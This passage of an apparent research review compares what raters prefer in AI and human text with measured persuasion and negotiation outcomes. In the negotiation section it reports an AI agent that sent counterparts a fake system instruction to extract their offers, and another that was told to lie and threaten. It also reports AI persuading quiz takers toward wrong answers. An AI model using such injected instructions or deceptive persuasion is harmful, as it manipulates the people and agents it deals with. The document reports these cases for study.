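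When raters compare AI text with human text, they also seem to favour warmth, as they tend to prefer the AI's politeness and empathy. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked 156 people and three language models to write feedback on someone's performance, such as a piano recital. Each scenario specified the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and most gave the speaker the goal of being informative, kind, or both. Evaluators choosing between human and AI replies picked the AI's in 66% of trials.

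The details make this look less like a preference for niceness. The AI's advantage was largest when the goal was to be informative, where its replies won about 72% of the time. When evaluators compared a reply written for the stated goal with one written for a different goal, they chose the first 75% of the time if a model had written both, and 66% if people had. A reply that was nice whatever the goal would have lost many of these comparisons. The models also relied more than people did on hedging and indirectness, which are polite but fairly distant, even where people would offer compliments or show interest.

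The raters in this study therefore paid attention to purpose, but they judged whether a reply suited its goal, and no pianist reported feeling encouraged or learning anything. Zhao and Hawkins also compared authors rather than tones, so the 66% may reflect better prose or more careful reading of the instructions.

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found a similar result for empathy in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. In their study, 556 people read descriptions of personal experiences and compared AI and human replies. They preferred the AI's replies and found them more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and when they knew which replies were the AI's.

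But people who rate AI empathy highly don't necessarily choose it. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then chose a card from a deck labelled "HUMAN" or one labelled "AI", read a reply that actually came from that source, and rated it. They chose the human deck significantly more often, but rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. The final study in the series used participants' own experiences.

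The result is less paradoxical because the choices and ratings measured different things. In each situation, participants picked a deck before seeing the reply, so their choice mainly reflected who would be comforting them, while their rating reflected the words they read. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger suggests that effort may be part of the explanation, because a person who puts effort into a reply signals that the recipient matters, though participants thought the AI had put in more effort. Cameron adds that people might accept clumsier empathy from someone who knows them well. The ratings also have a selection problem, because only people who chose the AI deck on a given trial rated an AI reply, and they may have been more open to it.

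A text's supposed author can also affect its rating without affecting its influence. In the second Science experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was a person rated its quality 0.64 points higher, but the label did not significantly affect how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

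### Why the findings differ

Most of the apparent conflict comes from treating correlations and comparisons between authors as tests of warmth. Preferred answers in the large datasets may be cooler because better models use fewer unnecessary words. Raters may prefer AI condolences to a student's because they are more fluent or more attentive. The two studies that deliberately changed the tone of AI replies, the first Science experiment and the comparison of Llama models, found no clear effect on overall preference or rated quality. Friendliness alone probably changes ratings of ordinary AI answers only a little on average. Experiments show a larger effect for agreement.

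The type of request also matters, though perhaps less than one would expect. In PRISM, preferred answers to greetings were 3% more human-like than rejected ones, but this difference wasn't significant. In the Arena data, answers about life advice were more human-like than answers about coding, yet raters preferred the less human-like answer within every topic. Both datasets are general-purpose, and Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky point to other research in which people seeking emotional support wanted more empathetic language. For those requests, warmth may be part of the task. If a grieving person wants comfort, a report of feeling comforted is evidence that the answer succeeded, but the same report after a medical question is only weak evidence that the answer was right.

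Ratings may also depend on whether the rater is the person being affirmed. In the Science experiments, participants read replies that approved of their own behavior, real or imagined. The forum's voters, who had nothing at stake, had reached the opposite verdict on the same disputes. This suggests that users would reward agreement more than third-party raters would, but no bystanders rated the same replies in the experiments. Having a real stake also didn't clearly increase the effect. Agreement added less to quality ratings in the live chats than in the imagined disputes, though the format differed too.

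If the difference is real, the choice of rater affects which kind of flattery earns high ratings. A tenant in a dispute may rate an assistant highly for calling the landlord unreasonable. A contractor rating the same answer has no stake in the dispute and may notice that the assistant never asked about the broken window.

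## Rated persuasiveness and measured persuasion

Health agencies and political campaigns often draft several versions of a message, and they commonly choose between them by asking members of the intended audience how convincing each one is. The answers measure perceived persuasiveness. Measured persuasion is the change in belief or behaviour that a message causes, estimated against a control group that didn't see it. Researchers have recorded both for many of the same messages, so they can check directly whether the messages people rate highest also change belief or behaviour the most.

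### Ratings of human-written messages

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which earlier studies had collected persuasiveness ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of pairs, which O'Keefe reported was not statistically significantly different from the 50% expected by chance.

The 58% success rate was almost exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance, though. If the pairs are independent, random guessing would pick the better message in 75.5 of the 151 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of √151 / 2 = 6.1. A 58% success rate means about 88 correct picks, which is two standard deviations above that average. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 66%, so the ratings may have had little or no value for picking the better message.

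Errors in the measured effects could also make ratings look less accurate than they are. Suppose the two messages in a pair differ only slightly, and an experiment identifies the better one 75% of the time. Ratings that picked the better message 66% of the time would then agree with the experiment in 0.66 × 0.75 + 0.34 × 0.25 = 58% of pairs. The 75% is hypothetical, but experiments on similar messages do sometimes pick the wrong one. Even if ratings were 66% accurate, someone who relied on them would choose the worse message about a third of the time.

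An earlier meta-analysis seems much more encouraging. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 correlations between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude towards what it advocated. The average correlation was 0.41, after an upward correction for measurement error. They concluded that ratings were valuable for developing campaigns.

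Joseph Cappella, another communication researcher, replied to O'Keefe in 2018 that perceived effectiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Reliability and efficiency are easier to defend than validity, since people can give consistent answers to a cheap questionnaire whether or not those answers predict anything. Validity depends on what the ratings are used to predict. They could accurately predict which people will change their minds but be a poor guide to which message will persuade them.

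### People and messages

O'Keefe made this distinction precise in 2019 with an invented dataset in which twelve people each see one of three messages. Each person rates the message, and a second score records how persuaded they are afterwards.

| Message | Rating and persuasion score of each person | Mean rating | Mean persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 and 48, 62 and 58, 72 and 68, 82 and 78 | 67 | 63 |
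| B | 50 and 50, 60 and 60, 70 and 70, 80 and 80 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 48 and 52, 58 and 62, 68 and 72, 78 and 82 | 63 | 67 |

Ratings and persuasion have a correlation of 0.96 across the twelve people, but ranking the three messages by rating reverses their order of persuasiveness. A campaign that chose the highest-rated message would run message A, the least persuasive.

The two scores can correlate strongly across people even when their message averages move in opposite directions, because people differ far more than the messages do. Scores within each message span 30 points, while the message averages are at most 4 points apart. The numerator of the correlation is the sum, over all people, of the product of the two scores' deviations from their means. Differences among people who saw the same message add 1,500 to this sum, while differences between messages subtract 32. Dividing the total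 of 1,468 by the overall variation of 1,532 gives a correlation of 0.96. Reversing the order of the messages barely changes this correlation.

The 0.41 and the 58% therefore don't conflict. The 0.41 is a correlation across people, meaning that those who find a message convincing tend to hold the attitude it promotes, while the 58% compares messages. In his 2018 review, O'Keefe also correlated the messages' rankings on the two measures within each of 35 studies, and the average correlation was −0.05. He wrote in the same review that a strong correlation across individuals would show that ratings could pick the better message, but a year later he called that reasoning simply wrong.

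Some of the studies that other researchers cited in favour of ratings could not have ranked messages. In one study of HIV-testing advertisements, people who rated the materials highly were more likely to say they would get tested. But every participant saw the same three advertisements and booklet, so the study could not compare them with other materials.

O'Keefe suggests that ratings may partly measure how ready a person already is to change. For example, a smoker who has set a date to quit might find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while a committed smoker finds it stupid. If only the first has quit six months later, their ratings will have predicted quitting even if the advertisement did nothing. Consistent with this account, several studies found that smokers who already planned to quit gave anti-smoking messages higher ratings, and that people who had received the HPV vaccine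 thought better of messages promoting it.

A pairwise comparison of AI texts avoids this problem, because one person judges both texts with the same sympathies. But it doesn't help that person predict which text would change more minds.

### Forecasts by campaign professionals

Practice at writing persuasive messages did not help people predict which ones would work in a study by David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues, described in Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The study tested 172 messages that campaigners had used on 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. To estimate each message's effect, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked for their opinions. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and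 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects.

The practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance. The practitioners had no meaningful advantage, although 91% of them worked directly on messaging. Neither experience nor expertise in an issue made their predictions more accurate. The public overestimated how easily people could be persuaded, but that error affects predictions of the size of a message's effect more than predictions of which message will work best.

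The experiment collected 67,215 responses, fewer than 400 per message even counting the control group, so its ranking was noisy and a perfect forecaster would not have matched it exactly. But both groups were judged against the same ranking, so the professionals should still have beaten the public if they knew more about what persuades people.

These forecasters were third-party raters, like the contractors who compare AI answers, whereas O'Keefe's review mostly covers people rating messages meant for them. Both groups were inaccurate, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't come only from judging on someone else's behalf. But this doesn't show that tone causes the errors, because raters whose choices are almost unrelated to actual persuasion could be rewarding a confident tone, a familiar argument, or nothing in particular.

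### Donation appeals written by AI

A message written by a person and one written by AI can differ more than two drafts by the same campaign, so ratings might be more useful for comparing them. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared human and AI appeals for donations. Each participant read six short social media posts, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people, asking for money for six real cancer research charities. Participants did not know who had written which post. They rated how much each post made them want to donate, how convincing it was and whether it gave a compelling reason. They could also divide a $0.10 bonus among the charities or keep it.

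In the first study, with 658 participants, the human writers were students with training in behavioural science. In the second, with 642, they were ordinary Americans competing for a $10 prize for the most effective posts. Both studies used the same AI posts.

| Author of the post | Mean rating, 1 to 7 | Share of bonus given per post |
|---|---|---|
| AI, first study | 5.09 | 14.2% |
| Trained students | 4.84 | 12.7% |
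| AI, second study | 4.81 | 13.3% |
| Lay writers with a prize | 4.46 | 10.5% |

In both studies, the AI posts received higher ratings and raised more money. The gain was only 0.15 of a cent per post in the first study and 0.28 of a cent in the second, though the small size of the bonus explains much of this. Authorship had a clearer effect on ratings than on donations. Its partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation a factor accounts for, was 0.016 for ratings in the first study and 0.021 in the second, compared with 0.002 for donations in both. An evaluator who saw only the ratings would correctly prefer the AI posts but could easily overestimate how much more money they would raise.

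Ratings predicted the effect of personalisation less well. Some posts were personalised to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, some were mismatched, meaning they addressed a different kind of reader, and some were generic. In the second study, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a significant difference. But AI posts were rated 4.93 when personalised and 4.94 when generic, and the slight increase for human posts was not significant. Mismatched AI posts were rated lower, at 4.55, yet across human and AI posts together, mismatched posts received 11.0% of the bonus, almost the same as generic ones.

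The evidence is less consistent on personalisation than on authorship. In the first study, personalised posts didn't raise significantly more than generic ones, so the ratings may not have reflected an effect of personalisation that appears only sometimes.

Caffier and colleagues also report that ratings correlated with donations at 0.34 and 0.38 in the two studies. Each observation is one person's response to one post, so O'Keefe's objection applies. Someone who cares about cancer research may both give more and rate every appeal more highly. The comparison of average donations is better evidence that ratings had some value here, because the researchers randomly varied which charity appeared with which kind of post.

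### Persuading people who are paid to be right

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion by how people answered a quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and chatted about each question with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

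| Persuader argued for | Quiz takers who followed Claude | Quiz takers who followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Overall | 67.5% | 59.9% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for wrong answers and to 62.4% when human persuaders did. A message that persuaded someone to choose a wrong answer could cost that person money.

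Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. This would fit the confidence heuristic, but their figures support only a small effect. Claude used more maximizers, words such as "completely" and "totally" that mark the extreme end of a scale. In a statistical model, this difference accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's 7.6-point advantage. Claude also used fewer hedges and fewer milder intensifiers, such as "deeply", but neither difference explained any of the advantage.

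A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 weakens the case further. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude, yet on the question types common to both studies it was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders. This comparison is less secure because the researchers recruited the two groups separately. Liu and colleagues also caution that their word counts ignore context and that emphatic words may simply accompany some other feature that persuades people. Length could be one such feature, since Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14.

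Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on, from about 13 points on the first question, by about one point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Among quiz takers who had remained at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, later compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no comparable drop with human persuaders. A message's success can therefore depend on what its recipient has learned from earlier messages, which a rating of that message alone would not capture.

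### AI against human persuaders

Across the early experiments, AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by a fiftieth of a standard deviation (g = 0.02). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.048 to 0.093, so the data are consistent with a small advantage for either side.

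That average combines very different experiments. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages rather than conversations. The estimates varied much more than chance would explain. One of the results in AI's favour comes from an early version of the quiz experiment.

Two of the 12 estimates are ratings of how effective people found vaccination messages written by GPT-3, rather than measurements of persuasion. Hölbling and colleagues preferred outcomes closer to real changes in belief or behaviour and used ratings only where a study had nothing better. But including them assumes that ratings can stand in for persuasion, and O'Keefe's review casts doubt on that.

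In later experiments with newer models, AI was clearly more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. The control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. AI also outperformed professional charity canvassers by 5.9 points.

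AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims persuaded more. This may help explain the earlier null result, since many of the studies in the meta-analysis limited AI to a single short message, which removed much of its advantage.

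Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that emphatic wording explains AI's success. Their AI persuaders used fewer maximizers, hedges and milder intensifiers than people did, and adjusting for all three left AI's advantage intact. Emphatic wording may have helped slightly in the quiz, but AI evidently doesn't need it to persuade people.

In these experiments, recipients' ratings generally moved in the same direction as persuasion. When the researchers limited the length and speed of the AI's responses, recipients rated its arguments about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by a similar amount. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points. However, recipients found the limited version more human, although it persuaded them less.

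However, these ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with recipients' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Recipients' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. A recipient who reports learning a lot may therefore be describing a conversation that was persuasive but not necessarily informative.

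In a final experiment, AI competed with 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control conversation, and AI raised 21.3 pence more. Participants also rated AI higher than the canvassers on every quality the researchers asked about, including empathy and how enjoyable it was to talk to.

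This is the best case for trusting ratings, because it combines real donations with a large, consistent difference in what people said about their partners. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, and as Hackenburg and colleagues note, those who had been convinced may have judged everything about their partner more favourably. The gap between AI and the canvassers was also much larger than the gap between two campaign slogans. Ratings may distinguish a very effective persuader from a mediocre one but be unable to rank two answers from similar models.

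The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who returned, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Their earlier donations were real, but measured persuasion depends partly on how long after the conversation it is measured.

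### What writers prefer and what persuades readers

People may also prefer persuasive text when AI writes on their behalf. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people to write paragraphs about political issues and then to edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. The writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know which version was which rated the AI version's author 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points friendlier on a 100-point scale.

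In a further experiment, AI writing was more persuasive the more it distorted how the writer came across. The writers' preferences and the readers' responses therefore seem to align, but this doesn't establish that readers were persuaded by confidence or friendliness. The largest change was in how informative the paragraphs seemed, at 23.4 points on a 100-point scale. Being more informative would be a good reason for writers to prefer a paragraph and for readers to change their minds.

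### Changing minds and prompting action

A change in attitude is better evidence of persuasion than a rating, but many texts are meant to make people act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the conversations that change attitudes most also produce the most action. AI models tried to persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a petition website.

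The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study (8,000 participants) and by 19.7 in the second (9,950 participants). They also made people more favourable to the petitions. But the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation was significant.

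These correlations are imprecise. With only 15 conditions, a result of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight conditions, a result of 0.18 is compatible with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. The data show that a researcher can't assume the version with the larger effect on attitudes will also get more people to act, but they don't show that attitudes and actions are unrelated.

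In the first study, telling the AI to provide facts and evidence about the issue changed attitudes by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but had about the same effect on signing. In the second study, this strategy was again among the best at changing attitudes, but it produced the fewest signatures of all eight. The most signatures came from letting the AI combine all the other strategies, which included appeals to emotion, asking for commitments and helping people plan when and how they would act. Choosing the factual strategy because it changed more minds would have meant about 7 or 8 fewer signatures for every 100 people.

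Participants' own reports had the same limitation. In the first study, attitudes changed more in the conditions where people said they had learned more, with a correlation of 0.87. This correlation compares versions of a conversation rather than people, so O'Keefe's objection doesn't apply, and it suggests that asking people the right question can sometimes identify what changes minds. But the correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15. Both correlations were almost the same in the second study.

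Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Facts can persuade someone who disagrees, but someone who already agrees may need a reason to act now. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and signing a petition takes little effort, so more demanding actions might follow a different pattern. The fundraising experiment may have raised so much partly because it told people what an individual donation would achieve, a strategy suited to prompting action.

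The difference would matter for a letter asking a landlord to return a rental deposit. A landlord who disputes the debt may need to see the terms of the lease. One who accepts that he owes the money but keeps delaying payment may respond better to a deadline and the tenant's bank details, even if he would rate a letter full of legal arguments as more convincing.

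## Tone and results in negotiation

If the landlord answers the tenant's letter with an offer, the exchange becomes a negotiation. Researchers can score its result more easily than a change of mind, because they can decide in advance what every possible agreement is worth to each side.

### How to score a negotiation

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $500 for a used laptop and the seller would accept anything above $300. A deal creates $200 of value, and the price determines how it is split. At $400 each side gains $100, while at $380 the buyer gains $120 and the seller $80. If they don't agree, neither gains anything from the other.

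Price is a distributive issue: one side's gain is the other's loss. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) contrast distributive issues with compatible issues, where both sides want the same thing, and with integrative games, where the sides care about the issues to different degrees. For example, a tenant might value moving in a week early at $300, while the early date costs the landlord only $50. If the tenant pays $150 extra for it, the tenant gains $150 and the landlord gains $100, for a total gain of $250 that haggling over the rent alone would not have created.

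A negotiation score has three parts: whether the sides reach a deal, how they divide the value, and how much value the deal creates. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built on business-school cases, sets the value of each outcome in advance, so a language model's score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of its tone. Researchers can also measure subjective value by asking negotiators how satisfied they feel.

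Prices in completed deals can mislead, because they leave out the deals a negotiator lost. A buyer's expected gain is:

expected gain = d × (v − p) + (1 − d) × f

The chance of a deal is d, the item is worth v to the buyer, the average price is p, and the buyer gains f from the next-best option if the talks fail. Suppose a buyer who uses a warm tone gets the laptop 80% of the time at $400, and one who uses a tough tone gets it 60% of the time at $380.

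| If the talks fail, the buyer | f | Warm tone | Tough tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes without | $0 | $80 | $72 |
| Buys the same laptop elsewhere for $440 | $60 | $92 | $96 |
| Has to pay $550 elsewhere | −$50 | $70 | $52 |

A warm tone costs the buyer $20 in the 60% of negotiations where a tough tone would also have won a deal, or $12 per negotiation on average. It also wins deals in another 20% of negotiations, each worth $100 minus the value of the fallback. The two tones break even when the fallback is worth $40, and the warm tone is better when it is worth less, even though it always gets a worse price.

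These numbers are invented, and they assume that warmth wins extra deals. Whether it does depends on the setting.

### Warm and tough offers to human sellers

The cleanest test of tone comes from four studies by Jeong, Minson and colleagues, *Communicating with warmth in distributive negotiations is surprisingly counter-productive* (poster, 2017; Management Science, 2019). They first asked 355 people to write an offer to an online seller in a warm or a tough style, keeping the amount the same. Warm writers said hello, expressed gratitude, hedged and made indirect requests. Tough writers used more negations and bare commands. "Tough" here seems to mean blunt and firm more than hostile.

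In the field experiment, the researchers posed as a buyer on Craigslist, a classified ads site, and messaged 775 people selling used iPhones in 15 cities. According to the poster, they asked for a 20% discount and randomly varied the style of the message.

| Seller's response | Warm message | Tough message |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the offer | 68.5% | 69.5% |
| Made a counteroffer | 22.8% | 17.6% |
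| Accepted | 8.7% | 12.9% |
| Average discount from sellers who didn't reject | 13% | 15% |

Bluntness didn't drive sellers away, and those who were willing to deal gave the blunt buyer a slightly larger discount. The difference is $6 on a phone listed at $300.

The gap was larger in the laboratory, where 98 pairs of people bargained over an item and earned money according to their results. Buyers made the same opening offer but adopted a warm or a tough style. Warm buyers paid 401.25 on average, about 15% more than the 350.45 that tough buyers paid. Sellers who faced a warm buyer made more aggressive counteroffers and extracted more concessions as the bargaining went on. They didn't enjoy the negotiation any more than sellers who faced a tough buyer, although a study of this size could easily miss a small difference.

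Part of the laboratory effect may not be due to wording. The laboratory experiment fixed only the opening offer, so buyers who had been told to be warm may have felt they ought to give way later. The field experiment measured the response to a single message with a fixed request, so its smaller effect is probably the better estimate of what tone does alone.

In the last study, 103 people read three warm and three tough messages. For each message, they predicted how likely the buyer was to get the item, get a substantial discount and be sold something again, and how enjoyable the buyer would be to deal with. They expected the warm messages to be more likely to win a substantial discount, the opposite of what the other studies found.

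This study comes closer than the evidence on confidence or empathy to the stronger claim about tone, that raters can favour a text that does worse. Its participants were third-party raters, and they misjudged the outcome itself. Raters who merely enjoy courtesy could set that aside if told to judge effectiveness, but these raters were already judging effectiveness. The study is limited because it compares styles on average, without a known result for each message rated, and because participants scored messages one at a time instead of choosing between two drafts.

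### AI agents that bargain with each other

Warmth did much better in a tournament among AI agents. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people to write instructions for AI negotiators in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, a preprint later published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The resulting 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations, some about the price of a table or a chair and others about rental or employment contracts with several issues to trade. GPT-4.5 scored each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendly, sympathetic and understanding) and for dominance (forceful and pressing one's own interests). An agent could score highly on both.

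The regressions in the paper's appendix show how warmth helped. For the contract negotiations, they imply these differences between two agents instructed to be equally dominant but 50 points apart in warmth.

| Outcome | Effect of 50 more points of warmth |
|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | From about 62% to 69% |
| Agent's own points, all negotiations | +130 |
| Agent's own points, completed deals only | −30 |
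| Counterpart's rating, all negotiations | +0.30 |
| Counterpart's rating, completed deals only | Less than 0.01 |

An agent earned about 1,800 points from a completed deal, so warmth was associated with a loss of less than 2% per deal, and the extra deals more than made up for it. Even that figure may overstate the effect of warmth. If a warm agent completes difficult negotiations that a cold one would have abandoned, those deals will lower its average even if its tone doesn't reduce its points in the others.

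The evidence on dominance is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that dominant agents claimed more value but were prone to impasses. In completed contract deals, a dominance score 50 points higher was associated with about 20 more points for the agent. For negotiations over price, the main text describes a highly significant advantage, but the estimate in the appendix is only about 1.3 standard errors above zero, well within the range of chance. The estimate for warmth in price negotiations is similarly weak, at about 1.4 standard errors above zero. The appendix also shows almost no relationship between dominance and the chance of a deal. Telling an agent to be tough may change little, as in Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment with AI agents trading on people's behalf, where aggressive instructions had no detectable effect.

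The tournament also didn't isolate tone. Participants chose their agents' tone along with everything else, and some cold agents were bad for other reasons. One agent that scored zero for both warmth and dominance was told to "Be the worst negotiator possible". Another, "The Art of the Deal", scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance, and its creator told it to lie, make threats and use personal attacks. Other agents routinely walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Comparing agents like these with courteous ones measures the effects of incompetence and abuse as well as cold wording. Jeong and colleagues' tough buyers were much milder, which may explain why they lost so few sellers.

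The negotiating agent "Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its author told it to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It was good at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving its counterparts satisfied. But warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in the points agents earned.

One of the best agents at claiming value sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from first to final, and then used their answers against them. Its counterparts' ratings placed it in the bottom 12% of agents. But the agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations received the second-highest ratings. It was instructed to analyse its goals, its limits and the other side's priorities before bargaining, and to hide that analysis. An agent that gets a good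 result can therefore receive high or low ratings from the other side, depending on the tactics it used.

AI agents supplied these ratings too. In a validation study, their ratings correlated with human ones at 0.576, accounting for about a third of the variation in the human ratings. The AI ratings are therefore a fair substitute for human ratings when averaged over thousands of negotiations, but a poor one for a single conversation.

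The table above also suggests that the ratings had little to do with tone. Counterparts rated warm agents higher overall, but the difference nearly disappeared among completed deals, so warm agents seem to have earned their higher ratings by reaching more deals. However, ratings hardly varied among completed deals, so they would be of little use for telling a good bargain from a bad one.

### What recipients say they would concede

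In *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026) studied both the senders and the recipients of the same messages. In two experiments with 1,532 participants, people imagined negotiating with a bicycle repair shop over price, warranty and delivery time, and wrote one sentence to the shop. A writing assistant then advised them to sound either assertive, to get a better offer, or friendly, to make a better impression. Slightly under half revised their message.

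In the second experiment, 52.7% of writers revised their message after advice to be assertive, compared with 44.6% after advice to be friendly. The first experiment found a smaller, non-significant difference in the same direction. The writers had learned from the scenario that they would need to be tough, so these results may be of little use for judging what people want from an assistant in general.

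In a third experiment, 408 people took the shop's side and each rated ten of the messages on a scale of 1 to 9. Assertive revisions lowered their stated willingness to make concessions, from 5.20 to 4.71 when the advice had come from an AI model that analysed the original message, and from 5.16 to 4.19 when the writer had received standard advice. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier experiments had found that anger could win concessions. Friendly revisions raised how much recipients expected to enjoy working with the customer again, from about 3.8 to between 4.6 and 4.7.

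The recipients here reported what they would do, with no money at stake, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Craigslist experiment. Their answers resemble the mistaken predictions in Jeong and colleagues' last study more than the phone sellers' behaviour, so people may overestimate how much politeness affects them.

But the messages also differed. Hagedorn and colleagues' measure of negative tone combined assertiveness with irritation and anger, and in their scenario the shop had already made considerable concessions. An irritated reply to a generous offer could well make a real shopkeeper less generous. The main analysis tested friendly revisions only for the impression they made, so the experiment is evidence that a sharper tone is a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that extra warmth would have helped.

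### Rapport over repeated dealings

All of these negotiations were single encounters. The board game Diplomacy is closer to a continuing relationship. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and arrange alliances in private messages. Their promises are not binding, and they have to deal with one another again the next turn.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had a language model label eight tactics in messages from online games between people. They compared each player's use of a tactic with the number of centres the player gained that year. All eight tactics correlated positively with gains. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20), and was about 0.15 for compliments and reassurance.

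A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of the variation in gains, and warmth may have caused less than that. Players who write more messages use more of every tactic, though Li, Ng and colleagues report that the tactics were still linked to gains after they adjusted for frequency. A player who is doing well may also have more allies to be friendly with. Apologies had a correlation of 0.18 with gains, more likely because players apologise after taking a neighbour's territory than because apologising wins territory.

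Eventual winners used more of the tactics than losers did, even among players who held the same number of centres at the time. This makes it less likely that a strong position explains the whole pattern. But the comparison combines all eight tactics, so the winners may have been better at planning moves or sharing information without being any friendlier.

### When warm wording is worth its price

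In one-off haggling with a person over a price, preferring the warmer message is probably a mistake. Warmth did not bring Jeong and colleagues' buyer meaningfully more sellers, so no extra deals made up for the smaller discount. The loss is small on a single phone, but it would be larger for an assistant that writes thousands of such messages, or in longer bargaining if the laboratory result holds there.

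The preference makes more sense when failing to reach a deal would cause serious problems and the other side might walk away. A buyer who needs the laptop tomorrow should accept a slightly worse price for a better chance of a deal. Jared Curhan, one of the tournament's researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side is cold.

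In the contract negotiations in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, which covered several issues, warmth increased the total value created only by making deals more frequent. Among completed deals, it had no detectable effect on total value, even though warm agents asked more questions and friendly questions can reveal what the other side cares about. A rater who prefers the warmer agent in such a negotiation would often be right because warm agents reach deals more often, as they do in negotiations over price.

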